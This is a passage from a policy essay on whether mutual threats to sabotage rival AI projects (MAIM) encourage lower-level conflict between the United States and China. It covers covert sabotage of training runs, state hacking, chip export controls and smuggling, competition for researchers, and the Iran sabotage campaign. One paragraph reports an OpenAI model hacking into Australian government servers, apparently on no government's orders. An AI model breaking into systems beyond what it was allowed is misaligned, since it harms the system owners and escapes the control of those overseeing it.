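As a simplified example, suppose two states each hack an AI company ten times a year, and the company knows only how active each one is. The company will think both are equally likely to be behind any given attack. If one state increases its rate to 30, the company will be 75 percent sure that state is behind each attack. The quieter state could then add several attacks without becoming the main suspect.

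Criminals provide cover in the same way, so a wave of cybercrime could lead states to hack more even if no government had become more confident that MAIM would prevent escalation. A researcher who saw cybercrime and state hacking rise together might wrongly attribute the increase in state hacking to a licensing effect.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that scholars exaggerate the attribution problem, because an attacker who wants to force a concession has to state a demand, which usually reveals its identity. This reasoning applies better to enforcement than to licensed sabotage. A state that damages a training run to make a rival abandon a bid for dominance needs the rival to understand why, while a state that only wants its own company's product to come out first has no demand to make and can stay anonymous.

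### Sabotage that causes self-doubt

A developer may even give up because of hidden sabotage, since it blames its own staff or methods for the failures. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, built a mathematical model of this effect with Stuxnet in mind.

In the model, a state has a project whose true chance of success is b, but it sees only a signal, θ. Without sabotage, θ equals b. With sabotage,

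θ = b / (1 + γ)

where γ measures how much worse the project looks than it is. The sabotage does no physical damage in the model, so its only effect is on what the target believes. The attacker also threatens sanctions that will cost the target S if it continues, and the target gains V if the project succeeds. The target does not know whether the attacker is capable of sabotage. If it puts the chance that the attacker is not capable at p, it estimates its own chance of success as

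pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ

and gives up if that estimate is below S/V.

Suppose success is worth 100, sanctions would cost 30, and sabotage makes the project look half as promising as it is, so γ is 1. A target unaware that sabotage was possible would give up if its chance of success appeared to be below 30 percent. The table shows what happens as the target becomes more suspicious.

| Target's belief that it faces a capable saboteur | If sabotaged, it gives up when its true chance is below | If left alone, it gives up when its true chance is below |
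|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| Close to 100% | 30% | 15% |

Sabotage works best against a target that does not expect it. A target that is almost certain it is being sabotaged corrects for this and behaves as it would have without sabotage. The attacker still can't stop, because the target would then overcorrect and persist with projects that have only a 15 percent chance of success. Vićić and colleagues also warn states against claiming abilities they lack, since a bluff makes the target more optimistic about its projects without any sabotage to offset that optimism.

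The model probably overstates the effect because it holds the target's suspicion fixed, when a poor result should make sabotage seem more likely. If every true chance of success is equally likely at the outset, a target that initially sees a 20 percent chance of sabotage should raise that to 33 percent after a poor result. Under sabotage, it would then give up when its true chance of success was below 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the table.

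This complicates MAIM, which asks states to expect sabotage. The more firmly they expect it, the less it can discourage them by making them doubt their own work, and the more the threat has to rest on real damage. States might also keep up a steady level of sabotage just to stop rivals from becoming overconfident, which would be enforcement even if it resembled the low-level conflict that the paradox predicts.

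AI developers would have trouble telling sabotage from bad luck. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced most of them to faulty hardware. If such failures are independent of each other, the total for a run of that length will commonly vary by about 20 either way, so another 20 caused by a saboteur would hardly stand out. Interruptions do little damage, however, because developers save copies of the model during training. A model that finishes training and turns out worse than expected is a bigger problem, since the developer may never learn the reason.

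An insider has already sabotaged model training at a large company. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in one of its research projects. The company did not suggest that any government was involved.

It may be just as dangerous to mistake an accident for sabotage. A company that lost weeks of work to a software bug might sincerely suspect a foreign state, and its executives might prefer that explanation to admitting that their engineers were at fault. The government would have to rely largely on the company's records to decide whether anyone had attacked it. If officials already believed that their rival was ready to sabotage the project, they could mistake an accident at a tense moment for the first in a series of attacks.

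### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

States have recently prepared to damage infrastructure and have sometimes damaged it. American agencies warned in February 2024 that the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. Some of the intrusions were at least five years old. China publicly denied responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had seemed to acknowledge the campaign at a private meeting and link it to American support for Taiwan. That explanation does not involve superintelligence, and the earliest intrusions predate the MAIM proposal by years.

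In December 2025 hackers attacked about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. They damaged control equipment but did not cut off heat or electricity. Poland's prime minister blamed groups linked to Russia's intelligence services. In January 2026 the United States used cyber operations to support a military raid on Venezuela, not as a substitute for one. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived.

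AI has begun to do much of the work of cyber intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, with people stepping in only for the main decisions. The group sought information and did not try to destroy anything.

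Official warnings became more urgent a year later. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, CyberScoop reported. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The British agency described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. That description fits criminals at least as well as governments. A rise in crime is not evidence for the paradox, because criminals have no stake in whether their country wins an AI race and fear of a maiming attack has never deterred them.

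By early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had sabotaged a frontier AI project. Good sabotage looks like an accident, so some cases may have gone unreported. But nobody can yet check the claims about sabotage under MAIM against a real example.

### Does AI remove the limits?

Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is removing the constraints that kept cyber operations in the gray zone between ordinary competition and war. They cite Lennart Maschmeyer's finding that hackers face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control, so a faster or more destructive operation is usually harder to control. Bahrami and colleagues attribute this trade-off mainly to a shortage of skilled people, and they think AI agents could find weaknesses, write attack code and run many campaigns at once. Several of them work for companies that develop AI for hacking or sell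 protection against it, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well as expertise.

One proposal is to compare the speed of an attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers can disable 80 servers an hour in a datacenter whose staff can restore 100, the damage never builds up. If AI raises the attackers' rate to 120, the datacenter loses a net 20 servers an hour and eventually stops working, so the damage is lasting in practice even though each server could be repaired. But the staff can use AI too, and if it lets them restore 130 an hour, they can again repair servers faster than the attackers disable them.

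*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives no single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. It reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes such conflict distinctive. AI should strengthen some of these, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. The warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supports a moderate view of the change so far. The Centre said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

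The features that have kept cyber conflict contained will probably not all change in the same direction. Deniability should survive and may increase, because more groups will be capable of a sophisticated attack, giving the victim more suspects. The slow preparation that attacks require seems less likely to remain a restraint. A government with only a few ways into a rival's datacenters has reason to save them for an emergency, but if AI agents could find new ones every week, it could use some for minor thefts and disruptions. It could also reveal one as a warning and keep others in reserve, which would make hacking more useful as a deterrent than Lindsay and Gartzke thought possible. AI could therefore make the threat behind MAIM more credible and petty sabotage more common, without making that sabotage any safer.

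The reversibility of cyberattacks may matter less in an AI race, even if hacking techniques stay the same. After a blackout, a country gets its electricity back and has lost some money, but an AI developer that restores a damaged model cannot recover the weeks it lost. If the developer leads a rival by only a few months and its government believes that the first to automate AI research will win, the government could see that delay as a permanent loss.

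## Export controls and competition for researchers

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI program can block chip sales to the rival, and its companies can hire away the rival's best researchers. These methods are open, mostly legal, and unlikely to start a war.

Export controls are awkward examples of the stability–instability paradox. An official who tightens an export rule worries about lost sales and retaliation in kind, not about war, so deterrence can't have made the rule much safer to adopt. Export controls could still matter to the paradox if a rival saw them as more than a trade measure.

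### Moves and countermoves since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the means of making advanced semiconductors, as *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* explained to exporters. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, responded by making slower versions for Chinese customers. A year later the United States restricted those too, and extended the rules to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the purpose was to keep China from modernizing its military in threatening ways. The bureau tightened the rules again in December 2024.

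China had begun to retaliate by then. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and that summer it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its new round of controls, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States.

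China retaliated most painfully in April 2025, when it began requiring licenses to export several rare earths. Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. The immediate cause of the license requirement was new American tariffs, so the chip dispute had become part of a general trade war. Since then both governments have loosened their restrictions as well as tightened them.

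| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules | Requires licenses for exports of several rare earths |
| July–September 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Discourages companies from buying the H20 and tells them to stop ordering another Nvidia chip |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own | Announces much broader rare-earth controls |
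| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Suspends the broader controls |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Reportedly tells customs agents to keep the H200 out |
| By June 2026 | Puts Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist | Puts 10 American companies on its export control list and restricts government purchases from 46 |
| October 2026 | Orders civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | Protests |
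| November 2026 | Requires licenses for chip exports to five more countries and for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Threatens countermeasures |

The suspensions of November 2025 followed a truce between President Trump and Xi Jinping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set its own suspension to end on November 9, 2026, and the two governments later extended the truce as a whole to January 10, 2027. The H200 decision went further than a suspension, because the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped the presumption that it would refuse H200 sales. The revision requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough of the chips and that the buyer has adequate security.

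In June 2026, China moved against US rare-earth and defence firms, choosing its targets with some care. They included MP Materials, a rare-earth producer partly owned by the Pentagon (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*). Analysts quoted in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) warned of further trouble.

Economic retaliation explains the restraint in this record better than any threat against AI projects does. In the simple model, g − c − eL, a new export rule with a gain (g) of 8 and a retaliation cost (c) of 2 is worth about 6 when the chance of war is close to zero. If China can raise c to 9 by withholding rare earths, the rule is worth about −1, even though war is no more likely.

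### The rule of November 2026

The newest American rule applies to chips that never enter China. It requires licenses to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to American-owned buyers. It also covers datacenters anywhere that provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

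Chinese officials objected the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted and said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

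The rule took effect on November 19, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on chips. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and of keeping AI under human control. This is not a clear case of the paradox, even though relations between the leaders were stable while the dispute over chips continued. Xi was using "strategic stability" to describe relations in general, and Chinese officials treated the new rule as a danger to those relations, without suggesting that good relations made it harmless.

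### Smuggling and rented chips

The October 2022 ban on exporting AI chips to China created a reason to smuggle them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. In December 2025, on the same day that President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

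The case that has caused Nvidia the most trouble involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Washington had just closed off sales to Chinese companies abroad, but sellers needed no license to supply Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

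Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire, who favors strict controls, considers this the most important question and complains that Huang did not answer it.

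Renting chips abroad probably matters more than smuggling them. Until the November rule, a Chinese company could legally use chips it could not legally buy, as long as they were in a foreign datacenter. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on one in the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and, in a forecast that predates the rule, 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

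If the rule works, it will slow Chinese developers, but it may also make them harder to watch. American officials can ask the operator of a datacenter in Malaysia what a customer is doing and threaten to cut off the operator's supply of chips, but they can't do either with a datacenter in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips.

### The gap in computing power

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI datacenters. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its buildings, calculated how much heat those could remove, and inferred how many chips the buildings could run. They estimated that the site's capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure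 is between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacenter in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity as the central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Limit on a datacenter's service to Chinese companies under the November rule | About 760 |
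| Huawei's datacenter at Horinger | 81,000 |
| All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 |
| Foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent in 2026 | About 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| Three million H200 chips | About 3 million |

The third row is Epoch AI's estimate of 907,000 chips multiplied by 0.76, the computing power of each chip relative to an H100. A single American site therefore has more computing power than all of those chips combined, although Huawei has also sold other chip models.

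A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about national totals, but estimates of chip production also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is limited most by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In its full report, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028, when Nvidia's lead in the chips themselves will matter more.

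American export policy could change China's supply of AI computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

### A substitute for sabotage, or a slow version of it?

Export controls may replace harsher acts, because a government that can slow a rival with a licensing rule has less reason to sabotage the rival's training runs. With a licensing rule, unlike secret sabotage, nobody is injured, existing datacenters keep running, the rival knows who is responsible, and negotiators can trade the rule away, as they did with other export rules in November 2025.

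Export controls work only while the rival needs to buy what they restrict. As China makes more of its own chips and memory, each refusal to sell will hurt it less, and an American government that still wanted to slow it down might turn to the methods on the MAIM escalation ladder. Controls also give China a reason to cheat, as they did with distillation, so the policy that reduced the risk of American sabotage may also have encouraged Chinese theft.

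Export controls can also be read less reassuringly, as a slower way of doing the same damage as a maiming attack. A rival that loses a year of progress for lack of chips is no better off than one that loses it to hackers. If the country imposing the controls is also racing ahead in AI, the rival may see the controls and the race as parts of the same bid for dominance.

American sources give this reading some support. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are about the pursuit of advanced AI, not semiconductors. Three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the newest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), has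 a title that sounds even more alarming, but its text applies "super intelligence" to ordinary chips, servers and cloud computing. The release is therefore poor evidence of a plan to build superintelligence, though an official in Beijing might still read it that way.

So far neither government has acted as if the controls were part of a bid for a decisive lead. The United States has offered China the H200, and China has discouraged its companies from buying it, partly to help Huawei. These choices would be unlikely if Washington were seeking such a lead or Beijing believed it was about to lose everything because it lacked chips. China's public complaints in November were about trade and industrial development. Chinese officials may say other things in private, but their conduct fits Mazarr's account of experts who see AI as a gradual contest.

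This could change if American policy became harder to reverse. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are more advanced than the H200. He also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of an important class of Dutch chipmaking machines. If American companies automated AI research while the Blackwell ban was in force, negotiators could no longer offer the best chips to calm China's fears.

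### The Cold War embargo

The United States has used a technology embargo against a nuclear rival before. It began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948, and in November 1949 it agreed with its allies to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The committee kept lists of goods with military uses, and members agreed not to sell these goods to communist countries without the other members' consent. CoCom eventually had 17 members and lasted until 1994.

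The embargo followed the political mood much more closely than the nuclear balance. If nuclear stalemate had encouraged the embargo, controls should have become stricter as the stalemate became firmer. But the embargo began when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and CoCom's members shortened their embargo lists in 1954 and 1958, while the Soviet arsenal was growing. Trade in technology expanded further in the 1970s, when each superpower could destroy the other, and Washington tightened its controls again after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

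The timing of the chip controls doesn't fit a licensing effect any better. The controls began 29 months before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, and since then the US government has loosened them about as often as it has tightened them, usually in step with trade talks. The long-term trend is toward stricter controls, but the growing value of AI and the discovery of new loopholes are enough to explain it.

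CoCom's history also gives little support to the idea that an embargo replaces harsher acts. The KGB set up a unit called Line X to obtain Western technology through theft and front companies. In 1981 a Soviet officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell revealed how much the unit had taken. Gus Weiss, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, later wrote that the CIA responded by getting faulty chips and flawed designs to the Soviets. His account is hard to check, but if it is right, the embargo encouraged theft, which then led to sabotage.

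The comparison is weaker for retaliation. The Soviet Union sold little that the West could not do without. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and it has already used them to win concessions.

### Competition for researchers

Chips are of little use without researchers who know how to use them, and many of those researchers are Chinese. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference had studied and where they worked. Among the top fifth in 2022, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. The share working in the United States had fallen from 59 percent to 42 percent in three years, while the share working in China had risen from 11 percent to 28 percent. But most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers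 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Companies do most of the hiring, for ordinary business reasons. When Meta set up a superintelligence lab in 2025, seven of the first eleven researchers it announced were born in China. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead AI research that year, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. American companies recruit from each other just as aggressively.

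In 2008 China began the Thousand Talents program, which offered scientists abroad money and laboratories to come to China. It stopped publicizing the program after American investigators began scrutinizing participants, and Reuters reported in 2023 that a quieter successor called Qiming was recruiting semiconductor experts. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young scientists and engineers come without a job offer. These programs support a policy of catching up that long predates the fear of superintelligence.

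The United States has mostly tried to keep people out. Since 2020 it has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, though President Trump later spoke of welcoming 600,000 of them. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists.

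Visa limits may stop some spies, but unlike an embargo on chips, they can also strengthen the rival country by pushing talented researchers toward it. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. Many of these scientists went to China.

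China has also tried to stop its own experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, officials barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China during a government review of the company's sale to Meta.

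These measures seem to come from fear of losing people and secrets, and governments that feel safe from escalation would have little need for them. MAIM also cannot have prompted them, because the Journal's report appeared a few days before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal.

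## How lower-level rivalry could set off a larger conflict, and what could limit it

Theft, hacking and trade restrictions between the United States and China have not led to fighting so far. But governments that expect such conflict to stay small could be wrong. If they are, an AI deterrence threat might encourage incidents that set off a larger conflict.

### Misread intrusions and accidents

Governments misread each other even when one is trying to reassure the other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which American and Chinese teams faced a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to calm Beijing. This deeply alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now in an ideal position to attack because it would be harder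 to hit.

An intruder in a computer network is harder to interpret than a carrier. Suppose an AI company finds foreign hackers in its systems. Its government thinks that sabotage of the current training run would do 30 units of harm, on the scale used earlier. It could prevent this by disabling the hackers' own systems, but the retaliation would do 6 units of harm. It will strike if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 20 percent. In a quiet month it might estimate 5 percent, since nearly all earlier intruders were only spying. After a failed summit it might estimate 25 percent and strike, even though these hackers are doing just what the earlier ones did.

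Policy advice can raise such estimates too. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends setting up diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing. A Chinese official who read the report would have some reason to assume the worst about the next American intrusion, even if the offer of talks was welcome.

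AI systems can also break into networks without orders from any government. Cory Alpert's opinion essay *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) recalls that news of an OpenAI model hacking into Australian government servers broke during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had been Chinese, Washington would have had to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in, even though an intelligence agency that had ordered it would say the same thing.

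*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack. They concluded that a government should prepare its response plan and tools for rapid analysis before such a crisis, because developing them during one would be hard.

### Pressure to act before it is too late

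A state can also escalate without misunderstanding anything. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead, and its rival occasionally sabotages a training run in secret, which sets the leading country back six weeks each time. No single delay is worth a war. But after two of them the lead is down to about three months, and after four it is almost gone. If the leading country expects the sabotage to continue, it may decide to attack the rival's datacenters while it is still ahead.

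A trailing country can come under similar pressure from trade restrictions. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, cut off sales. Japan had roughly two years' supply in storage, and its naval leaders argued that the country would grow weaker every month and should fight soon or not at all. The comparison with China's need for chips is loose, because Japan was already at war in China and faced no nuclear deterrent. Still, the embargo shows that a measure short of force can lead to war if it convinces the other side that waiting will weaken its position.

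Players in games about AI have behaved similarly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable.

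RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes another exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants considered measures that might help American AI development but endanger stability in a crisis. How seriously they considered these measures depended on what advantage they expected the first country with AGI to have. Small losses should therefore be most dangerous when leaders think the race will have a single, permanent winner.

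*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth in the model, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. The following payoffs are invented to illustrate that structure. The game is symmetric, so each entry shows only one state's payoff.

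| | Rival refrains | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 10 | 3 |
| State sabotages | 12 | 5 |

Sabotage earns each state 2 more whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get 5 instead of 10. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. With the payoffs above, if any sabotage ended cooperation for good, neither state would gain from sabotage as long as both saw at least a two-in-seven chance of another round. A state that expected the next breakthrough to settle the race would see a smaller chance. Root is more hopeful that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to terrorists, could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

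### Projects that go into hiding

A developer that has suffered sabotage will try to prevent more of it. It may stop publishing research, dismiss foreign staff and move its most important work to a secret or buried site. A state preparing a bid for dominance would do the same things. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI development and ignores demands for transparency, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

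How much a rival can infer from secrecy depends on how many harmless projects are also secret. Suppose again that one large project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and that every bid is hidden. If only one ordinary project in fifty is hidden, about half of all hidden projects are bids. But if years of petty sabotage have driven half the ordinary projects into hiding, only about 4 percent of hidden projects are bids. A government that still treated secrecy as near-proof of a bid would then be wrong about 24 times out of 25, and its own sabotage might have caused much of the secrecy.

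### The hair-trigger objection

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were referring to such mistakes when they warned of a hair-trigger balance. Neither side could tell when its rival's research had reached the critical moment, and a policy of threatening attacks would make a wrong guess more dangerous. In his later essay, Mazarr says the worst feature of MAIM is that it would lock both countries into threatening war over ambiguous conditions.

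Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that a state that feared a rival's project would be tempted to attack it even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that without agreed rules the rival could not know how far the attack would go. They expect an escalation ladder that both sides understood, backed by talks and inspections, to reduce that uncertainty.

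Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with a race in which both governments are already frightened, and argue that an escalation ladder would make that race less chaotic. Mazarr compares it with a gradual contest in which neither government expects sudden defeat, so a doctrine of sabotage could introduce fear that wasn't there before. His account fits what analysts report of Chinese thinking today, but it might stop fitting soon after a company automated AI research.

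Even for frightened governments, an escalation ladder would prevent fewer misreadings than its supporters hope. The Chinese team in Swaine's simulation could see exactly where the carrier was but still misjudged its purpose. Covert sabotage is an even worse signal because the attacker tries to make it look like bad luck.

### The campaign against Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program. That campaign is the longest modern case of enforcement by sabotage, and it ended in open war.

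In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant would use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that fuels reactors. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium further for a bomb, much as an AI that writes commercial software can also do AI research. Iran has always said its program is peaceful, but international inspectors later concluded that it had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons until 2003.

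The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some broke, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built the worm, though neither has officially admitted it. According to the journalist David Sanger, one American aim was to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Security researchers found the worm in June 2010, and Iran was soon running more centrifuges than before.

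Killings accompanied the hacking. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel. Less than three months after the attack on Abbasi, the government put him in charge of its atomic energy organization. Israel accused Iran of bomb plots against its diplomats in India, Georgia and Thailand in early 2012. Neither country went to war over the hacking, the killings or the alleged plots.

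A diplomatic agreement slowed the program more than the sabotage did. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment, gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and let inspectors watch the rest. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

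When the sabotage resumed, Iran responded by enriching more and revealing less.

| Attack | Iran's response |
|---|---|
| July 2020: an explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz | Says it will build a replacement inside the nearby mountains |
| November 2020: assassins kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier weapons work | Parliament orders enrichment to 20 percent and new restrictions on inspectors |
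| April 2021: a blast cuts the power at Natanz | Announces enrichment to 60 percent, close to weapons grade |
| June 2021: an attack damages a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Removes the inspectors' cameras and keeps them out for months |

The sabotage probably wasn't the only cause of these steps. Iran also wanted relief from sanctions, and higher enrichment gave it something to bargain with. It had started building an underground plant at Fordow years before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so fear of airstrikes may have been enough to drive some of the work underground. But the timing of the responses suggests that the attacks at least gave Iranian hard-liners an argument. The attacks also reduced what other governments could see of the program, just as it was getting closer to a bomb.

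By 2024 American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks. Iran had also become less able to retaliate. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defenses. The friendly government in Syria fell that December. On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. Abbasi was among the dead. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a third site nine days later. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed more than a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

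Covert action therefore delayed a war at most. It may have done so for about fifteen years, giving negotiators time to reach the 2015 agreement. But nobody can show that Israel would have attacked around 2010 without Stuxnet, and the sabotage of 2020 and 2021 may have brought war closer. MAIM's supporters want only to hold off superintelligence for some years while governments arrange something better. The Iranian record suggests that sabotage can give governments that time, but that they may waste it.

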